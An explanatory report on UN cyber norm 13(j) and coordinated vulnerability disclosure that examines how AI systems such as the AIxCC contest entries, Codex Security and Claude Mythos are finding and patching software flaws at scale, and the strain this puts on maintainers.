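# Reporting Software Vulnerabilities Under the UN Cyber Norm When AI Finds Them at Scale

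## What the UN norm asks and how flaws are normally reported

Norm 13(j) is a voluntary United Nations norm about vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that someone can use to make a system do what its owner does not allow. A group of government experts recommended it in 2015 as one of eleven norms on how states should use information and communications technologies (ICTs). Under the norm, states should encourage people who find vulnerabilities to report them responsibly, and share what they know about remedies. A remedy is anything that removes or reduces the danger of a flaw, such as a patch, a changed setting or advice to switch something off.

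In 2015, finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person a lot of time. AI systems now find flaws faster than many maintainers can fix them (a maintainer is the person, team or company that can change the software and release a fix), and a state can use the same systems to collect flaws in secret. Whether the norm can still work depends partly on its wording and partly on the reporting process that states are supposed to encourage, which researchers and maintainers built around the speed at which people work.

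### The wording, piece by piece

The norm is a single sentence in paragraph 13(j) of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). States should "encourage responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities". They should also "share" what they know about "available remedies", with the aim of reducing and perhaps removing threats to ICTs and the infrastructure that depends on them.

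Norm 13(j) addresses only states. Companies, volunteer maintainers and security researchers do almost all the reporting and fixing, but they have no role in the text. In 2021 China proposed that makers of ICT products commit to telling users promptly about serious vulnerabilities and offering remedies. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) includes this idea in a long list of proposed norms, none of which won consensus. So a software company that fails to act on a report for a year has not breached 13(j); at most, its government has failed to encourage it to do better.

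"Encourage" is a weak verb because it is hard to show that a state has failed to do it. A law, a web page with an email address or a speech at a conference could each count as encouragement. By contrast, norm 13(k) says a state should not harm the information systems of another state's emergency response teams, and a state can break that norm with one identifiable act.

The 2015 experts did not define "responsible reporting". Security practitioners usually called telling the maintainer about a flaw before telling the public "responsible disclosure", but they now mostly prefer "coordinated disclosure". The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), gives one reason for this preference, which is that at least two parties with their own interests have to work together.

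The second verb, "share", is stronger, but it asks states to share only information on "available" remedies. The 2015 report lists sharing information about vulnerabilities themselves separately, among confidence-building measures that states might consider "on a voluntary basis".

### Where the norm came from and what force it has

Experts from 20 states negotiated the text over four sessions between July 2014 and June 2015 and reached consensus. They included experts from China, Russia, the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom, which all have a strong interest in what other states may do with software flaws. On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly adopted its resolution on the report, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015), without a vote. Russia's representative had introduced the draft on behalf of a group that included China,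 India and the United States. In it, according to the United Nations committee record, the Assembly welcomes the experts' report and calls on member states "to be guided" by it.

The norm has no legal force, because the experts offered their list as recommendations for "voluntary, non-binding norms". They wrote that such norms do not seek to limit or prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. Norms set out expected conduct, which other governments can use to judge a state's actions and intentions. The experts also acknowledged that some states, particularly developing countries, might be unable to carry out the norms until they had acquired the capacity.

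In the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report*, written by a working group open to all member states, governments reaffirmed the eleven norms and again called them voluntary and non-binding. Discussion has moved to the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on ICT security that began work in 2026.

### What the 2021 guidance added

In 2021 the United Nations published guidance on each of the eleven norms, written by a later expert group. Paragraphs 60 to 64 cover 13(j) and are much more concrete than the norm itself.

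The experts say states should make sure vulnerabilities get attention quickly, before malicious actors can exploit them. To that end, they recommend vulnerability disclosure policies, which are published rules telling a finder where to send a report and what will happen to it. They present coordinated disclosure as a way to make reports and requests for help routine between countries and their emergency response teams. They suggest that states consider legal protection for researchers and for penetration testers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Other suggestions include impartial frameworks to guide decisions on handling vulnerabilities, curbs on their commercial sale, and guidance on which technical details to publish. The experts also point to regional bodies as places where states can reach a shared understanding of how disclosure should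 work. For the details, they defer to international technical standards. *UN Cyber Norm J*, an explainer from the digital policy observatory Digital Watch, identifies the relevant standard as ISO/IEC 29147 on vulnerability disclosure.

Most of these items are phrased as things that states "could consider" or "can develop". They are advice, so it would be hard to show that a government that did none of them had broken a commitment. Little of this advice has become more binding since, including the advice on protecting researchers. During the 2021–2025 working group, El Salvador proposed a separate norm to better protect people who break into systems in good faith to address vulnerabilities. Kastelic records that this proposal also failed to win consensus.

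Interface's *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2024), a policy paper by Sven Herpig, offers more practical help to officials who have to carry out the norm. It sorts sixteen measures into three tiers. The baseline has five: designate a point of contact and a coordinator, adopt a government disclosure policy, give researchers legal protection and certainty, push organisations to set up security contacts and disclosure practices, and offer guidance and services. The next tier up, which covers things governments "could" do, includes a procedure for deciding whether the government discloses the flaws it knows of, usually called an equities process.

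### What the norm leaves out

Norm 13(j) sets no deadline. The 2021 guidance uses the word "quickly" but doesn't specify a number of days. Neither text sets any other numerical target, such as how many reports a country's coordinators should be able to handle or what share of known flaws should have a fix. In 2015 this probably looked like ordinary diplomatic vagueness. It becomes a real gap when reports multiply, because a state can succeed in encouraging reporting and still leave maintainers with more reports than anyone has time to read.

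The norm also contains no duty for a state to disclose what it finds itself. The natural reading of "encourage responsible reporting" is that somebody else does the reporting. And the sharing clause does little to fill the hole. Consider a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists yet, usually because the maintainer does not know about it. With no fix there is often nothing "available" to share. (A state that had worked out a safe workaround and kept quiet would be on weaker ground, since a workaround is a remedy too.)

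There is also no explicit ban on stockpiling, in which a state keeps flaws undisclosed for later use in espionage, policing or attack. The subject has been raised at the UN. An undated, marked-up working group draft on the Cyber Policy Portal records concerns about "stockpiling of vulnerabilities" and about the lack of defined processes for disclosing them. The 2021 United Nations guidance comes closest to a ban in its paragraphs on a neighbouring norm, 13(i), which covers supply chain security. There the experts suggest that states consider national measures prohibiting "the exploitation of vulnerabilities in ICT products" where this may compromise systems and networks. Read literally, that covers much of what intelligence services do, but it is one optional item in a list of domestic measures and can hardly be called a rule against stockpiling.

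The purpose clause, however, supports a fair case that stockpiling flaws runs against the norm's aim, though the text does not prohibit it. A state that knowingly leaves a flaw open does nothing to limit threats to ICTs, and withholding one for years is hard to reconcile with the experts' concern for speed.

### How a flaw gets from finder to fix

Governments are meant to encourage coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes only after a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. The period of agreed secrecy is called the embargo. Publishing at once would reveal the flaw to attackers while every user is still exposed, but promising never to publish would give the maintainer much less reason to hurry.

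CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates vulnerability disclosures. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* splits the work into six phases adapted from an international standard.

| Phase | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finder | Finds the vulnerability |
| Reporting | Reporter, often the same person as the finder | Tells the maintainer, a coordinator or both |
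| Validation and prioritisation | Maintainer, coordinator | Check that the report is accurate and rank it against others |
| Remediation | Maintainer, sometimes with a coordinator | Prepares a patch or other remedy, which the reporter confirms |
| Public awareness | Finder, reporter, maintainer, coordinator | Publish an advisory |
| Deployment | Deployer | Applies the remedy to running systems |

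Practitioners call the third row triage, which means deciding whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and when to handle it. CERT/CC calls the maintainer the "vendor". A deployer is anyone who runs the software and has to install the fix, from a hospital to a person with a laptop. A coordinator is an outside party that helps the others work together, which matters most when one flaw affects many products.

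A flaw in curl went through all six phases in 2023. curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data over networks, and a huge range of other products contain it. Its founder and lead maintainer, Stenberg (2023), put the number of installed copies at over twenty billion in *how i made a heap overflow in curl*. Stenberg judged the flaw the worst security problem in curl for a long time, but it was handled in the ordinary way. The case is favourable because the maintainer was attentive and the finder did much of the maintainer's work.

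Stenberg had written the faulty code himself in February 2020, and the flaw went unnoticed for 1,315 days. The project repeatedly ran several automated code analysers over the program, and none of them found a problem in that function, though Stenberg thought a better set of tests could have caught it. The first assumption about human pace is that discovery is slow. A mistake can remain for years in some of the most widely used code in the world, with the source open to anyone, until the right person looks. Maintainers therefore plan their time on the assumption that serious reports will be few and irregular.

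The right person in this case was Jay Satiro, who reported the flaw on 30 September 2023, analysed it and wrote the patch. Satiro received 4,660 dollars, the largest bounty for a curl flaw up to then. The second assumption is that finders are few, and the embargo depends heavily on it. A maintainer can ask a known finder to keep quiet for two weeks, but can't ask a second finder nobody knows about. Rediscovery, where another party finds the same flaw independently, can therefore defeat an embargo without a leak. The fewer people who can find a given flaw, the less likely rediscovery is before the embargo ends.

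The maintainers rated the flaw "High", and it received a public identifier, CVE-2023-38545. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the international programme that gives each disclosed flaw a single name. Without that name, a maintainer's advisory, a company's scanning tool and a government warning could describe the same flaw in three ways, and an administrator would have to work out that they matched.

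The embargo came next, and curl's advisory, *SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow* (2023), gives the dates. On 3 October the maintainers told a private mailing list for distributors, the organisations that package software into complete operating systems. Red Hat, one of those distributors, opened its own record the same day (*CVE-2023-38545 curl*, 2023). The curl project also announced publicly that a fix was coming, so that organisations could find every copy of curl they ran and plan the update, as Help Net Security's *Curl project squashes high-severity bug in omnipresent libcurl library (CVE-2023-38545)* explained. On 11 October the project released the fixed version and the advisory together.

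The third assumption is that secrecy holds for weeks. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* caps embargoes on the private distributors' list at 14 days and states a preference for less than seven. The curl embargo ran for eight days after the distributors learned of it, but a Red Hat patch became publicly visible a few hours before it ended. Stenberg acknowledged the early release, and Red Hat apologised. A few hours probably did little harm, but open-source projects have a deeper problem because they often fix flaws in public. A contributor to oss-sec, a mailing list where practitioners discuss open-source flaws, pointed out that some attackers can infer Linux vulnerabilities from developers' public messages and code changes before distributors ship an update. This was already the weakest of the four assumptions before AI was involved, and the short limits on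 the distributors' list suggest that the people running it knew this.

curl released the fix eleven days after the report. That is quick, and it reflects the fourth assumption, that maintainers can keep up. The 11 October release addressed only two CVEs, and the person who found the more serious one had supplied an analysis and a patch. If two hundred reports had arrived in the same week, someone would have had to read and check them all to learn which one was urgent.

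Keeping up also involves more people than the original maintainer. Microsoft includes curl in Windows, so Windows users had to wait for Microsoft. On 2 November, three weeks after the release, Stenberg (2023), in *curl in Windows found vulnerable by scanners*, could tell a worried user only that a new version would arrive "in a coming security update". It came on 14 November, according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum (*Patch for cURL 8.4.0 CVE-2023-38545 ETA?*, Microsoft 2023), 34 days after the flaw and its fix became public. That was about three times as long as the project took to go from the first report to a release. The practical danger was modest, though, because the command-line tool was not open to the memory error in its default settings, according to the curl project.

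## Finding flaws with AI systems

The 2023 curl flaw went unnoticed for more than three years. AI systems have made the search for such flaws much faster and cheaper, so the assumption that discovery is slow no longer holds for anyone with access to a good model. It is hard to say how much faster the search has become, because companies now publish totals in the thousands and tens of thousands but count different things. Some count a model's unchecked guesses, and others count fixes that users can install.

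### How an AI system finds a flaw

Most of these systems combine a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with older testing tools. The model reads the code and proposes a possible flaw, such as a function that copies incoming data without first checking its length. It may also use static analysers, programs that look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. If the model is given the lines that changed recently, it can start there, which makes the search much easier.

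The system runs tests to check whether a hypothesized flaw makes the program misbehave. The usual test is fuzzing, which means feeding the program enormous numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Developers can also compile a sanitizer into the program, a checking tool that stops the program as soon as it misuses memory.

Fuzzing has trouble with programs that expect a complicated format. Random changes to a PDF file, for instance, mostly produce files that the program rejects at once. Language models are good at handling such formats. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined seven systems from a US government contest and found that they could work out the expected format from the source code and generate valid inputs. In several systems, the fuzzer also varies the model's inputs that nearly worked, and the model analyzes the fuzzer's inputs that reached the suspicious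 code but didn't break it.

Next the system reproduces the fault by running the same input again. It may need to do this more than once. One flaw in the contest crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that checked once discarded a correct finding. The system also has to work out which crashes share a cause, because one coding mistake can cause many different crashes, and several mistakes close together can look like one.

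Judging how dangerous a flaw is takes more context. The same crash may be unimportant in a tool that only its owner can start but serious in a program that accepts messages from strangers. Codex Security, a product OpenAI launched in March 2026, therefore drafts a threat model before it searches for flaws. The threat model describes what the software does, what it trusts and where it is exposed, and the user can correct it.

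In the last step, the system drafts a patch, rebuilds the program, replays the input that caused the crash and usually runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, it tries again using the error message. Some systems also fuzz the patched program for a few minutes, or ask a model whether the change fixes the cause of the crash.

### What a headline total can mean

People can count a flaw at any of five stages. A *candidate* is anything a system has flagged but nobody has checked yet. A *reproduced* flaw is one that a person or a machine has triggered again. A *confirmed* flaw is one that someone competent has also judged to be a genuine security problem. A flaw is *disclosed* once the maintainer has received a report about it, and *patched* once the maintainer has released a fix.

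The term "disclosed" probably causes the most confusion, because it suggests that the public knows about the flaw. In most of the totals below, it means that a maintainer was told privately. Companies also sometimes skip the confirmation stage and send maintainers candidates that nobody has checked.

It also matters who confirmed the flaws, because the company that sells the model, an outside security firm and the maintainer have different reasons to confirm one. Some totals include every flaw, while others include only those that somebody rated "high" or "critical".

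To know whether its encouragement of reporting under norm 13(j) is working, a government needs the number of vulnerabilities disclosed and the number patched. The number of candidate vulnerabilities mostly measures how much computing somebody paid for.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 together with ARPA-H, a health research agency. Teams had to build systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects, so they knew which flaws there were to find, which nobody knows for live software.

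Forty-two teams entered, and the semifinal took place in August 2024. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found 22 planted flaws (37% of all planted flaws) and patched 15 of them (25% of all planted flaws). They also found one real bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Seven teams went on to the final a year later.

For the final, the organisers set 48 scored challenges drawn from 24 projects, including curl, with 63 known flaws in total. Most of the flaws were handmade imitations of old ones, so that a model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. In 16 challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the project. In the other 32, the systems had to examine a specific change to the code. Each team could spend up to 85,000 dollars on cloud computing and 50,000 dollars on language models over about 143 hours. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, noted that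 the rules strictly prohibited human interaction. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper on its system, the systems also had no internet access except to approved language models and the resources needed for building.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers weighted each kind of submission by the developer time it would save or waste. An input that proved a flaw earned up to 2 points, a working patch up to 6, and a correct judgement of whether a static analyser's warning was right at most 1. A team could also submit a bundle linking its findings about the same flaw. A bundle could earn 7 points or lose 7, because a wrong link wastes the most time. Points shrank over time to half at the deadline. A team whose submissions were often wrong also lost part of its total. Theori, another security company, lost 16.3 points that way and finished third, 8.7 points behind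 Trail of Bits.

Of the 63 planted flaws, the seven systems together found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They patched about 80% of the flaws they found. Lower figures of 77% and 61% still appear, for instance in the slides of DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, but these use an earlier count of 70 planted flaws, which the agency later corrected to 63. These results are for all seven systems combined, and a single system would have done worse.

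Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability, so the ranking is a weaker measure of the quality of each team's AI than one might expect. Two strong rivals stalled partway through, probably because one huge challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space.

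Some of the planted flaws were also fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, on the same challenges and found 34 of the 63 flaws. The fuzzing found 30 of the 40 in C projects but only 4 of the 23 in Java projects. Six of the seven contest systems each found between 7 and 16 planted flaws that this fuzzing missed, mostly in challenges that pointed them to a recent change. Those additional finds were probably due mostly to the language models.

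Patches are harder to judge than discoveries, because a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 flaws, with proof of each, to two general-purpose repair agents. Experts read the patches that passed every automatic test and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed the program's behavior in ways that no test covered. The most accurate of the larger contest systems got roughly one patch in five or six wrong. The repair experiment used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a maintainer would still be unwise to accept such a patch without reading it.

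The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, six in C projects and 12 in Java. The systems produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws and 12 patches, perhaps because they had longer to sort through the results. One of DARPA's 18, in the Linux component systemd, was a rediscovery, since maintainers had found and fixed it at about the same time.

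DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of about 152 dollars per task. The slides show that a "task" was any successful submission, so a proof, a patch and a bundle for the same flaw counted as three. The figure therefore understates the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The teams spent about 359,000 dollars on computing and language models in the final, or roughly 5,000 dollars for each of the 54 planted and 18 real flaws, excluding salaries. This is still cheap, and close to the bounty for the 2023 curl flaw.

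All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open source, and DARPA set aside another 1.4 million dollars for using them on real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had earned 830,000 dollars of that money and found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take an interest. A Theori researcher said the company had signed agreements with fewer than five, partly because some organisations thought their own staff were enough and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, through a partnership with the US health department.

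For small projects, the obstacles are cost and hardware. The contest systems ran on rented clusters at hundreds of dollars per challenge, but Zhang and colleagues point out that an individual developer needs a cheap tool that runs on one machine.

### Google's and OpenAI's systems

Google's discovery agent, Big Sleep, is best known for finding a critical SQLite vulnerability. Google says it thwarted efforts to exploit that flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind's New AI Agent Finds and Fixes Vulnerabilities*. If so, an attacker already knew about the flaw when Big Sleep found it.

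In October 2025 Popa and Flynn (2025) announced CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that finds flaws and writes fixes for them. By then it had submitted 72 security fixes to open-source projects, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind unveils CodeMender, an AI agent that autonomously patches software vulnerabilities* (2025). SecurityBrief UK reports that CodeMender passes a patch to a human reviewer only after automatic checks suggest that it fixes the underlying problem and breaks nothing else. Maintainers can still reject the fixes it submits. The figures that follow are larger, but a proposed fix is much more useful to a maintainer than a suspected flaw.

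OpenAI began testing an agent called Aardvark with a small group of customers in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* records that the company renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. At the launch, OpenAI reported that in 30 days the product had scanned more than 1.2 million commits (recorded changes to code) belonging to outside users of the test version. The scan produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings.

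OpenAI reported no outside confirmation of those totals. The product tries to reproduce findings in an isolated environment "where possible", so the findings are best read as candidate vulnerabilities, some of which have been reproduced. OpenAI also said that false positives fell by more than half during testing, but this is hard to interpret without the starting rate.

The same announcement includes firmer evidence for a much smaller number of flaws. OpenAI had reported flaws to open-source projects including OpenSSH, PHP and Chromium, and 14 of its findings had received CVEs. Other people had also reported two of the 14.

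OpenAI's later work adds more human review before the model's findings reach maintainers. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme OpenAI started with Trail of Bits in June, security engineers review the findings and help with the patches.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's results are the largest and the best documented. In February 2026 the company said its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting (Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026). Two months later Anthropic decided not to release a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because attackers as well as defenders could use it to find flaws.

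Instead, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its 7 April announcement, named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could scan their own code and open-source code, and Anthropic promised up to 100 million dollars in free use of the model and 4 million dollars in donations to open-source security groups.

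The announcement described a few flaws that maintainers had already patched. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that a model can find old flaws in a well-tested project.

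Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the project's first month. The partners did most of the finding, in their own software, and outsiders have little to check the total against. Some individual results are more informative. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's figure is probably the most reliable in the update, because the code's maintainers judged the findings and fixed them.

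On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing membership to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, the company moved existing members into its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security professionals its strongest models with fewer safeguards. It also published a new total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found through Glasswing between April and July (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026).

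The number of flaws rated high or critical grew roughly threefold, from 10,000 in May to about 33,000 by October, though the October number also includes some from Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code. The October total of 129,000 is not directly comparable with the May figure because it covers flaws of every severity.

The October total comes from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That may be right, but partners with impressive results were perhaps more likely to reply, in which case scaling up from their answers would overestimate the impact.

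### Following one scan through the five stages

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes counts for most of the stages of this work. It pays six outside security firms to check some of the findings, starting with those that look most serious. The table shows the counts as of 2 November 2026 from Anthropic (2026), with definitions from Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

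| Stage | Count | What Anthropic includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or hypothesis, before any triage |
| Reproduced | No separate count | The outside firms reproduce findings during review; they have reviewed 6,376 |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Findings that a firm judged real, including duplicates and flaws the maintainer won't fix |
| Disclosed | 5,087 | Reports sent to maintainers of 680 projects |
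| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, which is a very good rate, but KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that they reviewed only about 17% of the candidates. Because the firms reviewed serious-looking findings first, applying that rate to the 37,966 candidates would not give a reliable estimate of the number of vulnerabilities.

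A real flaw can also be less serious than the model rated it. In the May update, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They agreed that 90.6% were real, but rated only 62.4% high or critical.

Almost two thirds of the disclosed flaws are closer to candidates than to confirmed flaws. An outside firm checked only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, partly because some maintainers ask for unreviewed findings, and it warns that these may include false positives.

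If the firms confirmed 6,009 findings and 1,862 reached maintainers by that route, up to about 4,100 confirmed findings may not have reached anyone who can fix them. The true backlog is smaller because the confirmed total includes duplicates, but Anthropic says it has many confirmed bugs it hasn't yet reported. A shortage of reviewers has left a private company holding a large collection of unfixed flaws in other people's software. Norm 13(j) puts no duty on the company.

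*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects when the dashboard opened in May. The disclosed count has roughly tripled since then, but it fell between October and November, after Anthropic discovered that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings and stopped counting the duplicates.

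VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the sharpest outside criticism. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in the argument, but it keeps its own public tally. By 9 November it had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers using two of them. This is a useful check on the larger numbers, but maintainers often release a fix without asking for a CVE, and the tally can't include what partners fix quietly in their own products. The low rate of attacks also doesn't show that the flaws were harmless, since one would hope for a low rate when maintainers hear about flaws before attackers do.

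VulnCheck also describes 7,349 findings as "made public". These are entries in Anthropic's public ledger, where each finding first appears as a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets others check later that Anthropic didn't alter the details. The project and the type of flaw stay hidden until the disclosure window closes, so for most readers the findings aren't public in any useful sense. VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes comes from the ledger's status labels and leaves out most of the 629 patches that Anthropic knows about.

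The VulnCheck evidence least favorable to Anthropic comes from curl. Of 34 published reports to the project from Anthropic's newer opt-in scanner, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on nine. Six of the 25 assessed reports, or 24%, were therefore real flaws, compared with the 94.2% from the outside firms. The scanner leaves much of the checking to maintainers, and curl is an unusually well-examined project with few easy finds left, which helps explain the gap. A single project can't give a general error rate, but curl's results show how different a finding can look to the person who has to decide whether to fix it.

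### Planted flaws and live software

AIxCC and Glasswing complement each other fairly well because they measure different things. DARPA knew which flaws it had planted for AIxCC, so it could count misses, and nine of the 63 flaws escaped all seven systems. Anthropic can't count misses in OpenBSD or Firefox because nobody knows how many flaws are left in them. Results from live software can show how often a reported flaw is real, but not what share of the real flaws a system has found, so a government that hears of 271 fixes in a browser can't tell whether they covered most of its flaws or only a small fraction.

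The contest's planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Ordinary fuzzing found more than half of them, and most of the challenges pointed the systems to a particular change in the code. A live flaw that has survived decades of review comes with no such hint. The OpenBSD and FFmpeg findings, though anecdotal, are therefore better evidence of what current models can discover than any percentage from 2025.

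The evidence on repair is weaker. The contest systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, but these were scored by a program, with no users to disrupt or maintainers to persuade. Anthropic put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity bug in live open-source code at two weeks. Patching is faster when the code's owner runs the tool. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for businesses, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Anthropic explains that these firms could change the code themselves, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who must first receive a report and decide whether to believe it.

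## Checking a finding and writing the report

Before a maintainer can act on a report, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, that an attacker could use it and that nobody has already reported it. If the finder doesn't do this work, the maintainer has to. AI systems have made some of it almost effortless, but they are still poor at judging whether a flaw matters.

A single discovery can involve many separate claims, as with two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs much of the web. The PHP project released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported that the flaws could let attackers take control of a server without logging in, and that operators, including government agencies, had taken websites offline as a precaution. Constantin (2026), in another article titled *PHP2Shell*, reported OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had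 found the flaws before attackers did. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reported that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the fixes came out.

Even if all these claims are true, they don't show that anyone broke into a real website. In *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, Syed and Khan (2026) therefore distinguish between AI-assisted research, attempted attacks and successful break-ins. They also see no basis for saying that the attackers used AI.

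### Reproducing the flaw

The finder first has to reproduce the flaw on a stated version of the software. CERT/CC asks reporters for the exact version, the tools they used and either proof-of-concept code or instructions. Stenberg's guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports* goes further and asks for a script or source code that the maintainers can build and run. The maintainers will need it later to test the fix, so if the finder leaves it out, they have to write it themselves.

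A crash or a tool's success message can be misleading. Syed and Khan propose that each organisation repeating a finding compare three runs. The finding passes (D) if the sign of the flaw appears on the vulnerable version (V), but not in a matching harmless test (N) or on the fixed version (F), so D = V ∧ ¬N ∧ ¬F. The harmless test catches a check that always reports success, and the fixed version helps show whether the suspected mistake was the cause. A new finding usually has no fixed version yet, so they would allow a private report without the third run.

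AI systems are now good at building reproducers. In *ignore the slop*, a 2026 blog post, Stenberg recalls that this used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and says it now takes a prompt or two. But a working reproducer no longer shows that a person has understood the flaw.

### Showing that an attacker could reach it

A fault that anyone can reproduce may still be harmless. When someone scanned curl with Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, the model labelled five findings as confirmed vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug. The other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described, so checking it first would have ruled them out.

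The weakest evidence that an attacker can reach a bug is a sequence of commands that makes a function misbehave. It is much better to show that a real application, set up in an ordinary way, would pass an attacker's data to that function. Stenberg (2026) complains in *Scrutinize our assessments* and earlier posts that AI models produce combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Arguing over such cases takes time even after the fix. In December 2025, curl fixed a bug that could be triggered only by a host name that the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The reporter wanted a CVE and appealed to MITRE, the organisation that rules on such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasoning three times before agreeing in June 2026 that the bug did not deserve one.

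A flaw can still be harmful even if exploiting it requires an unlikely chain of conditions. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory error in curl that an attacker could exploit only if many conditions were met. Stenberg thinks an attack would most likely just crash the program, but in the worst case a malicious server could run its own code on a user's machine. Curl rated the flaw High.

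A flaw's reach also depends on the setup. Syed and Khan point out that web servers can run PHP in different ways, and that a result under one may not hold under another. The headline of Constantin's article puts the flaws "in 70% of websites", which is probably the share of sites that run PHP rather than the share an attacker could have entered. A good report lists which setups the finder tested and which the finder only suspects are affected.

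Even a dangerous kind of flaw may not get urgent treatment. Five days after the emergency fixes, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another PHP flaw that could let attackers run code remotely, but this one did not get an emergency patch.

### Duplicates, contacts and fixes

People who run the same models over the same code tend to find the same flaws. Stenberg warns reporters that a project may already have seen their finding seven times. A finder can check the newest code, published advisories and its own earlier findings, but can't see other people's private reports. Anthropic's public ledger doesn't help much, since it initially hides which project a finding concerns. AI-written duplicates are also long and detailed, so a maintainer probably has to read further to recognise one.

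curl has responded by handling minor flaws in the open. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked finders to file low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where others can see what has already come in. Attackers can see it too, and Stenberg accepts that they get a slightly longer opportunity. Serious flaws stay private.

A finder has to look up a project's current procedure before each report, because a public post about a serious flaw exposes users and a private message to the wrong address may reach nobody. curl does not generally accept reports by email, and in July 2026 it took no reports from the public so that its maintainers could rest. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent by November, so more than a quarter had no recorded reply.

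If nobody answers, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. A newer option is Akrites, a shared response team that the Linux Foundation launched in June 2026 to give critical open-source projects a single disclosure channel. *Policy Pulse* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among Akrites's founding members.

Stenberg thinks a proposed patch is valuable even if it gets only 80% of the way to a fix. But the finder has to test the patch and understand it. In November, an AI-written report to curl suggested a fix that would have introduced the vulnerability the report described.

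### Having a person answer for the report

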